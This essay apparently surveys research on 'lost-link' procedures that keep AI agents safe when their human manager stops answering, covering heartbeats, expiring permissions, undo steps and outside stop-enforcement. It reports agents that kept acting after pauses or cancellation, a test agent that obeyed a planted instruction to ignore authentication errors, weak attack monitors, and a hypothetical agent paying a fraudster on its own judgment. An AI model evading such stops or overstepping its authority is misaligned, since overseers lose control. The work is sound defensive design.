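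The same rule can work for a small fleet and fail for a large one. Suppose each car asks for confirmation once in every 20 minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. A fleet of 200 cars sends ten requests a minute and hardly ever waits. A fleet of 800 would need 40 answers a minute to keep every car moving, so the queue grows until about 400 cars are standing in it, each waiting around 20 minutes. The figures are invented, but any fallback that relies on asking a person has such a limit, and an employee who approves requests from a growing number of agents will reach it too.

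Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. He suggests that this is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. He also doubts that a car stopped in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state at all. Agents could block each other too. If one stops while it has a shared file locked, others that need the file must also stop, even though each is following its own fallback correctly.

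Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions they send. Hicks would go further and have a car check with the control center, then perhaps the power company, and proceed cautiously on its own sensors. Both remedies replace hundreds of separate questions with one answer, but if that answer is wrong, every car acts on the same mistake.

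According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, Waymo apologized at a later city hearing and agreed with officials that its cars had relied too much on firefighters and police to move them. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Developers of AI agents have a similar reason to test for mass failures, since thousands of agents may depend on one model provider or messaging service. An outage there would cut them all off from their principals at the same time, and they would all ask their questions at once when service returned.

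## What would a lost-link procedure for an AI agent contain?

A complete lost-link procedure for an AI agent would have eight parts, each with a counterpart in the procedures for aircraft, drones or spacecraft. Existing software could do most of what these parts require. Published tests cover the parts separately, but nobody appears to have tested a whole procedure on an agent whose human principal had stopped answering.

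| Part | Engineering practice behind it | Software that could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of life from the principal | Heartbeat | Approval signed with a key that only the principal holds |
| Timeout | Command-loss timer | Timer outside the agent, with a length for each kind of action |
| Stages of reduced activity | Hold, then return, then land | Permissions that run out one after another |
| Operations to finish or undo | Critical-event rule | Stored undo step for each action |
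| Open channel for commands | Low-gain antenna in safe mode | Small program that keeps listening |
| Notice to those affected | Transponder code 7400 | Automatic status messages |
| Conditions for resuming | ICAO's rule that the pilot must act first | New approval, with old requests refused |
| End to waiting | Galaxy 15's 21-day timer | Retirement on a set date |

The closest published procedure is *Operations & Failure*, part of a guide to running an AI assistant securely. When the assistant cannot reach its operator, it starts no new tasks, pauses current ones at safe checkpoints and stops calling outside services. If contact isn't restored within a set time, the assistant shuts down, and only a person can restart it. The guide doesn't specify that time or report any test of the procedure. It also doesn't explain what the assistant should do when a task has no safe checkpoint nearby.

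### An agent with two jobs

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers and is also moving 600,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. One manager directs it. It started moving the records at midnight on Monday, in 60 batches of 10,000, and each batch takes an hour. For each batch, the agent locks the records so nobody can edit them, copies them, checks the copies, points the company's programs to the new copies, and unlocks them. After the last batch, it is supposed to delete the old database.

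At 10:30 on Monday a supplier emails to say its bank account has changed. The agent asks the manager whether to pay an €8,000 invoice into the new account. The manager usually replies the same day, but this time no reply comes.

### A sign of life that strangers cannot fake

The manager has to send the heartbeat deliberately, because an automatic one would show only that the manager's computer was on. A stranger must not be able to send it instead.

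*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, describes a mechanism that would suit an agent that needs its user's approval. The server that issues the agent's permissions sends a request to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses it. A click in the agent's own window does not count as permission unless that server backs it with a grant. Each approval could also show that the user is still reachable, just as each command resets a spacecraft's command-loss timer. The draft doesn't seem to have a rule for a user who never answers. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own document.

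People can't approve something every ten seconds, but programs can. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, designed signed heartbeats for an agent that hands out work to other agents. The parent agent signs a short message every ten seconds, and each sub-agent has to attach a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service checks the signature and the age of the message with a stored key and its own clock, and refuses any older than 30 seconds. If the parent stops, its sub-agents lose access within

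$$W_{\max} + \Delta + \epsilon$$

where $W_{\max}$ is the oldest heartbeat a service accepts, $\Delta$ is the interval between heartbeats and $\epsilon$ is the error between the clocks. With perfect clocks that is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2. Ordinary access tokens can last an hour.

In a trial with real language models, Deochake killed the parent of five working agents. With ordinary tokens, the agents made another 175 tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats set to a shorter limit, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds, then none. Deochake also planted an instruction to ignore authentication errors. The agent obeyed and kept trying, but the services refused all ten attempts.

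These trials stopped a program, which is a more clear-cut event than a person ceasing to respond. The method also fails if a thief copies the parent's signing key, because the thief can then keep sending heartbeats. Deochake allows a parent to sign heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection. A manager going on leave could do the same, but heartbeats signed for two weeks would stay valid for the full two weeks even if the manager died on the first day.

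An agent therefore needs two timers. One checks every few seconds that the programs around it are running, and the other counts the days since the manager last approved something.

### Permissions that run out

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. A stop command has to reach the agent, but a lease ends even if the agent is out of reach or ignores instructions.

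Kasselman and colleagues require every agent's credential, a kind of digital pass, to carry an expiry time, and they recommend short lifetimes with automatic renewal. Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but automatic renewal could keep a healthy agent supplied with new ones for years after its principal died. The checks before renewal mainly cover the agent's software and surroundings, though they can also include a statement from the operator. In a lost-link procedure, the program that renews credentials also has to check when the principal last gave a sign of life.

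Riskier permissions should run out sooner. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the longest lease for a permission $x$ at

$$\ell_{\max}(x) = \frac{L}{w(x)}$$

where $L$ is a fixed length and $w$ is a weight that rises with risk. With $L$ at 60 minutes, an agent may hold permission to read for up to 60 minutes and permission to write for 20. The issuer withdraws the permission at the end, with or without the agent's cooperation.

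The same formula could set the stages of a lost-link procedure. If $L$ is 28 days, permission to read has a weight of 1 and lasts 28 days. Permission to pay invoices the manager has already approved has a weight of 4 and lasts 7 days, and permission to start new work has a weight of 28 and lasts one day. These weights are invented, and nobody appears to have tried leases on this scale with an absent principal.

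A lease can also expire while an agent is cleaning up. If a stage begins at time $t$ and the agent needs time $u$ to finish or undo its work, the permission for that work has to last until at least $t+u$. Designers have to calculate $u$ in advance, and can keep it small by limiting how much work the agent leaves open at once.

### What to finish and what to undo

Database engineers have long broken big jobs into small steps, each paired with a step that reverses it. They call such a job a saga. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It sorts actions beforehand by whether they can be reversed fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

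The agent's two jobs include all three kinds of step. Moving a batch of records is fully reversible because the agent can move them back to the old database. It can ask a supplier to return a payment, but the supplier may refuse. Deleting the old database can't be undone, so the agent should never do it without a fresh approval.

The undo steps need information that an agent may no longer have. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores the inputs and results of every step so that software can reverse it even if the original agent is unavailable. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), however, SagaLLM still relies on a language model to find some of the inputs for the undo step, and the model can get them wrong. Prompting a model to recover is also error-prone, especially after several retries have cluttered its context. Fixed code is safer wherever the designers can write the undo step in advance.

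Undoing an action also requires permission. *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for agents, would require separate authorization for an undo step that changes an outside service. If a lost-link procedure withdraws every permission at once, it prevents the agent from undoing its earlier actions.

Payments need one more precaution. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's allowance and reserves part of it, in a single step, before each purchase. Without this, an agent allowed to buy one item could ask two helpers to buy one each, and both would be within their own limits. The reservation also leaves a record of any purchase that was under way when the link failed.

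### Making the stop hold

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a kit of ready-made parts that includes functions for pausing and cancelling. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five that could ask for approval before an action, the pause stopped only that action, and another running at the same time still went ahead.

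The fault occurs only when the agent does two things at once. Khan ran live models on tasks designed to allow this, and the fault let actions through in 215 of 1,200 runs. It did not appear on ordinary customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time. Khan also found actions that took effect after the framework had reported them cancelled or timed out.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before it reaches the outside world. Like the watchdog that MAVSDK uses for heartbeats, it does not rely on the code it guards. It blocked every violation found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each change. But an agent with a second route to the database could bypass it.

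Stopping the agent's program may not be enough either. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a message in another company's queue and a reservation with a supplier. The controller cancels the task, withdraws the agent's authorization and sees the program exit. But the message is still in the queue, and another program can act on it hours later.

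Their protocol has each outside service install a barrier that refuses requests made under the old authority, then collects a signed confirmation from each. If any confirmation is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the controller waits. In their small test suite, which involved no real outside provider, the barrier stopped a scheduled action in both runs that used one, while the action still took effect in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. A bank that offers no way to check or block a queued payment could not give the required confirmation.

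### Staying reachable and telling people

A paused agent must still be able to receive commands. In a test of *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on different devices, researchers left an agent without commands for two hours and then gave it a task. It completed the task on both kinds of computer they tried, but on one it took 26 seconds, up from 18 before the pause. They ran the test only once on each. They did not test a month-long wait, during which passwords can expire and other software can change.

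Under *Operations & Failure*, an assistant that loses its main channel is not allowed to look for another. This stops it from finding its own way around a shutdown, but it also means nobody hears about the problem. Like a pilot with a dead radio, the agent could try other channels and people, but only those its manager had listed beforehand. A small separate program could send the messages, so the agent would have no reason to search for other routes.

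Giving notice also matters when an agent loses access by accident. In *the authentication cliff* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an agent, a daily job search stopped working when a password-like token expired. The software logged the error but still marked each day's search as done, and eleven days passed before the agent flagged it. This is one anecdote, but it shows that when permissions expire, a safe stop can look like normal work unless something announces it.

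*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) describes a standard way to announce an agent's status. Each agent sends heartbeats to a server, and after 2.5 intervals without one, the server marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies anyone watching. The protocol monitors the agent, not its principal, so a lost-link procedure would need another status, such as "waiting for its manager". The server may discard an unreachable agent's live state after 24 hours, so an agent that expects to wait longer has to keep its own copy.

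### Coming back

When the manager returns, a reply to an old question should not restart all the agent's work. A "yes, go ahead" that was stuck in a failed mail server for a week is genuine, but it answers a question about the situation a week ago. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a number that changes whenever the agent's authority changes. When a request is about to take effect, a service can refuse it if it carries an old number. Shajari tested an implementation in only one domain.

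An agent that resumes from a saved state may repeat actions it has already completed. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may word its requests slightly differently, so the bank could treat a repeated payment as a new one. Khan also found one framework design in which an action completed before the pause ran again afterwards. The usual defence is to give each payment a reference number before sending it and to ask the bank about that number before trying again.

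The procedure should also tell the language model how long it has been waiting. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a companion program that tells its model how much time has passed since the user's last message, so that the model doesn't treat a days-old message as part of a current conversation. The manager needs an update too. *Calm Agent* (2026) recommends that a returning user be able to see the present state and the decisions needed without reading the whole history.

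### An end to waiting

Permissions tend to outlive their purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ai security when authorization outlives intent*, a vendor-written article, attributes to the security organisation OWASP the finding that credentials last an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. The figure is second-hand, but the problem is common enough that a procedure should set an end date for permissions.

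An agent's wait for contact can end without destroying its audit records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps these records whether the agent is suspended and can return to work, or retired and has lost its authority for good. *Operations & Failure* goes further and sets the assistant's email and calendar accounts to delete themselves after long inactivity. That removes accounts that a thief could use, but a company might lose correspondence it has to keep.

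Someone may also want to take over the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a fictional standard that opens a claim period for a named heir once a registry records the owner's death. Because thieves could bribe the registry to declare a living owner dead, the paper adds a delay in which the owner can cancel the transfer by giving a sign of life. A company could similarly let its owner appoint a new manager for the agent, with the change taking effect after three days unless the old manager objects.

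### The silent manager: a day, a week, a month

For the first 24 hours, the agent in the example keeps working. It holds the €8,000 invoice, pays other invoices that the manager has approved and continues to move records.

**After a day**, at 10:30 on Tuesday, the permission to start new work runs out. The agent is halfway through batch 35, so it finishes that batch at 11:00 and starts no more. The new database now holds 350,000 records, and the old one still serves the other 250,000. A minute before the deadline, the agent sent an approved payment to the bank and got no confirmation, so it checks the reference number with the bank instead of resending the payment. The notice program alerts the manager by phone and email, and then the company's owner. It also tells the supplier that the €8,000 is awaiting approval, using the contact details on file rather than those in the email, so that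 the real supplier can object if a fraudster sent the email.

**After a week**, at 10:30 on the following Monday, the agent stops all payments. The manager had approved nine invoices before going silent, and the agent has paid the five that fell due. It tells the suppliers of the other four to contact the owner. Then it moves the 35 batches back, because the software that points staff to the right database depends on the agent's permissions and will soon stop. Each batch takes 20 minutes to move, along with any edits staff have made since, so the work ends at 22:10. The agent's permission to change records lasts until 10:30 on Tuesday, more than 12 hours later. If that permission had ended at 16:30 on Monday, the agent could have moved only 18 batches, and staff would have lost access to the other 170,000 records.

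The agent could instead have finished the move, since the remaining 25 batches needed only 25 hours, but that would have put the whole company on a database the manager had not yet accepted. Moving records back is also a large operation to run unsupervised, so a company with a capable IT department might prefer to have the agent hand over the half-finished move on the second day. The manager has to make that choice before contact is lost.

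**After a month**, on the fourth Monday, the agent's permission to read also expires. The agent has already saved a list of open questions, unpaid invoices and completed steps. Software outside the agent cancels its remaining access passes, keeps the logs and marks it as retired. If the manager returns a day later, the company can set up a new agent from that list, but the old one does not restart by itself.

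If the agent had frozen at 10:30 on the first Tuesday, the 10,000 records in batch 35 would have stayed locked, and staff could not have changed a customer's address. Nobody would have known whether the last payment had gone through, and the person who restarted the agent might have sent it again. The suppliers would have had no explanation. When the agent's permissions ran out, staff would also have lost the 340,000 records already moved.

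Carrying on would have been worse. The agent would have finished batch 60 at noon on Wednesday and then deleted the old database. If the company had cancelled its contract for the new database on Tuesday, and only the missing manager would have told the agent, the company would soon have lost its only copy of the records. An agent that relied on its own judgment might also have paid the €8,000, perhaps to a fraudster, because the supplier had a good track record.

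### Outside enforcement or the agent's judgment

The evidence favors enforcing the limits from outside the agent. Khan's separate program worked regardless of what the framework did, and Deochake's services rejected an agent's attempts to continue. Kasselman and colleagues also want to keep credentials where the language model can't access them, so that nobody can trick it into revealing them. Companies already sell tools of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that stops an agent by blocking its credentials.

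An outside program works best when it doesn't have to judge the agent's behavior. Timing how long ago the manager last replied is much easier than detecting harmful actions. Axios also reports on an Anthropic system that watches for harmful actions. When it was tested ten times on 40 simulated attacks, it missed half of them every time and caught only eight every time.

But a simple timer doesn't account for planned absences, so a manager's two-week trip could cut off an agent that was doing the right thing. If the server that renews permissions crashes, every agent that depends on it stops at once. Deochake found that signing a few heartbeats in advance cut wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01% when the network lost a tenth of its messages, but those heartbeats cover only 30 seconds.

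A reasonable division is to let code decide when each permission ends and let the model choose what to do within those limits. The model could stop before the timer ran out if something looked wrong, but it could not extend its own permissions, even if it found a good reason in a calendar. The manager would have to lengthen the timer before the trip. This arrangement will sometimes stop useful work. Where stopping would be dangerous, a company should name the work that must continue and a second person who can authorize it.

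Someone also has to test how the model behaves within its limits. Developers could adapt the test in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), which gives an agent a server to check, orders it to halt after the first or second command, and counts the commands that follow. A lost-link version would leave the agent's question unanswered and count the actions it takes next.

### A short timeout or a long one

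Suppose the agent asks its manager 250 questions a year, and the manager takes more than four hours to answer one in ten and more than 24 hours to answer one in a hundred. A four-hour timeout would cause about 25 false alarms a year, and a 24-hour timeout two or three. But the longer timeout would let the agent move 20 more batches after the manager has really become unreachable, which would add six hours and 40 minutes to the work of moving everything back.

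The same choice arises on a scale of seconds. When a tenth of messages were lost, raising the age limit on Deochake's heartbeats from 10 to 30 seconds cut wrongful refusals from 1.11% to 0.15%, but it let an agent whose parent had stopped keep its access for 20 seconds longer.

A manager who has to restart the agent every other week because of false alarms loses time, and may also begin to approve requests without reading them or write a script that answers automatically. With such a script, the timer would keep resetting even if the manager were absent.

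The two sides of this dispute are easier to reconcile if the length of the timeout depends on the action it triggers. Pausing new batches after four hours does little harm, because the agent can resume with the next batch as soon as the manager approves. Moving 350,000 records back or retiring the agent should wait much longer.
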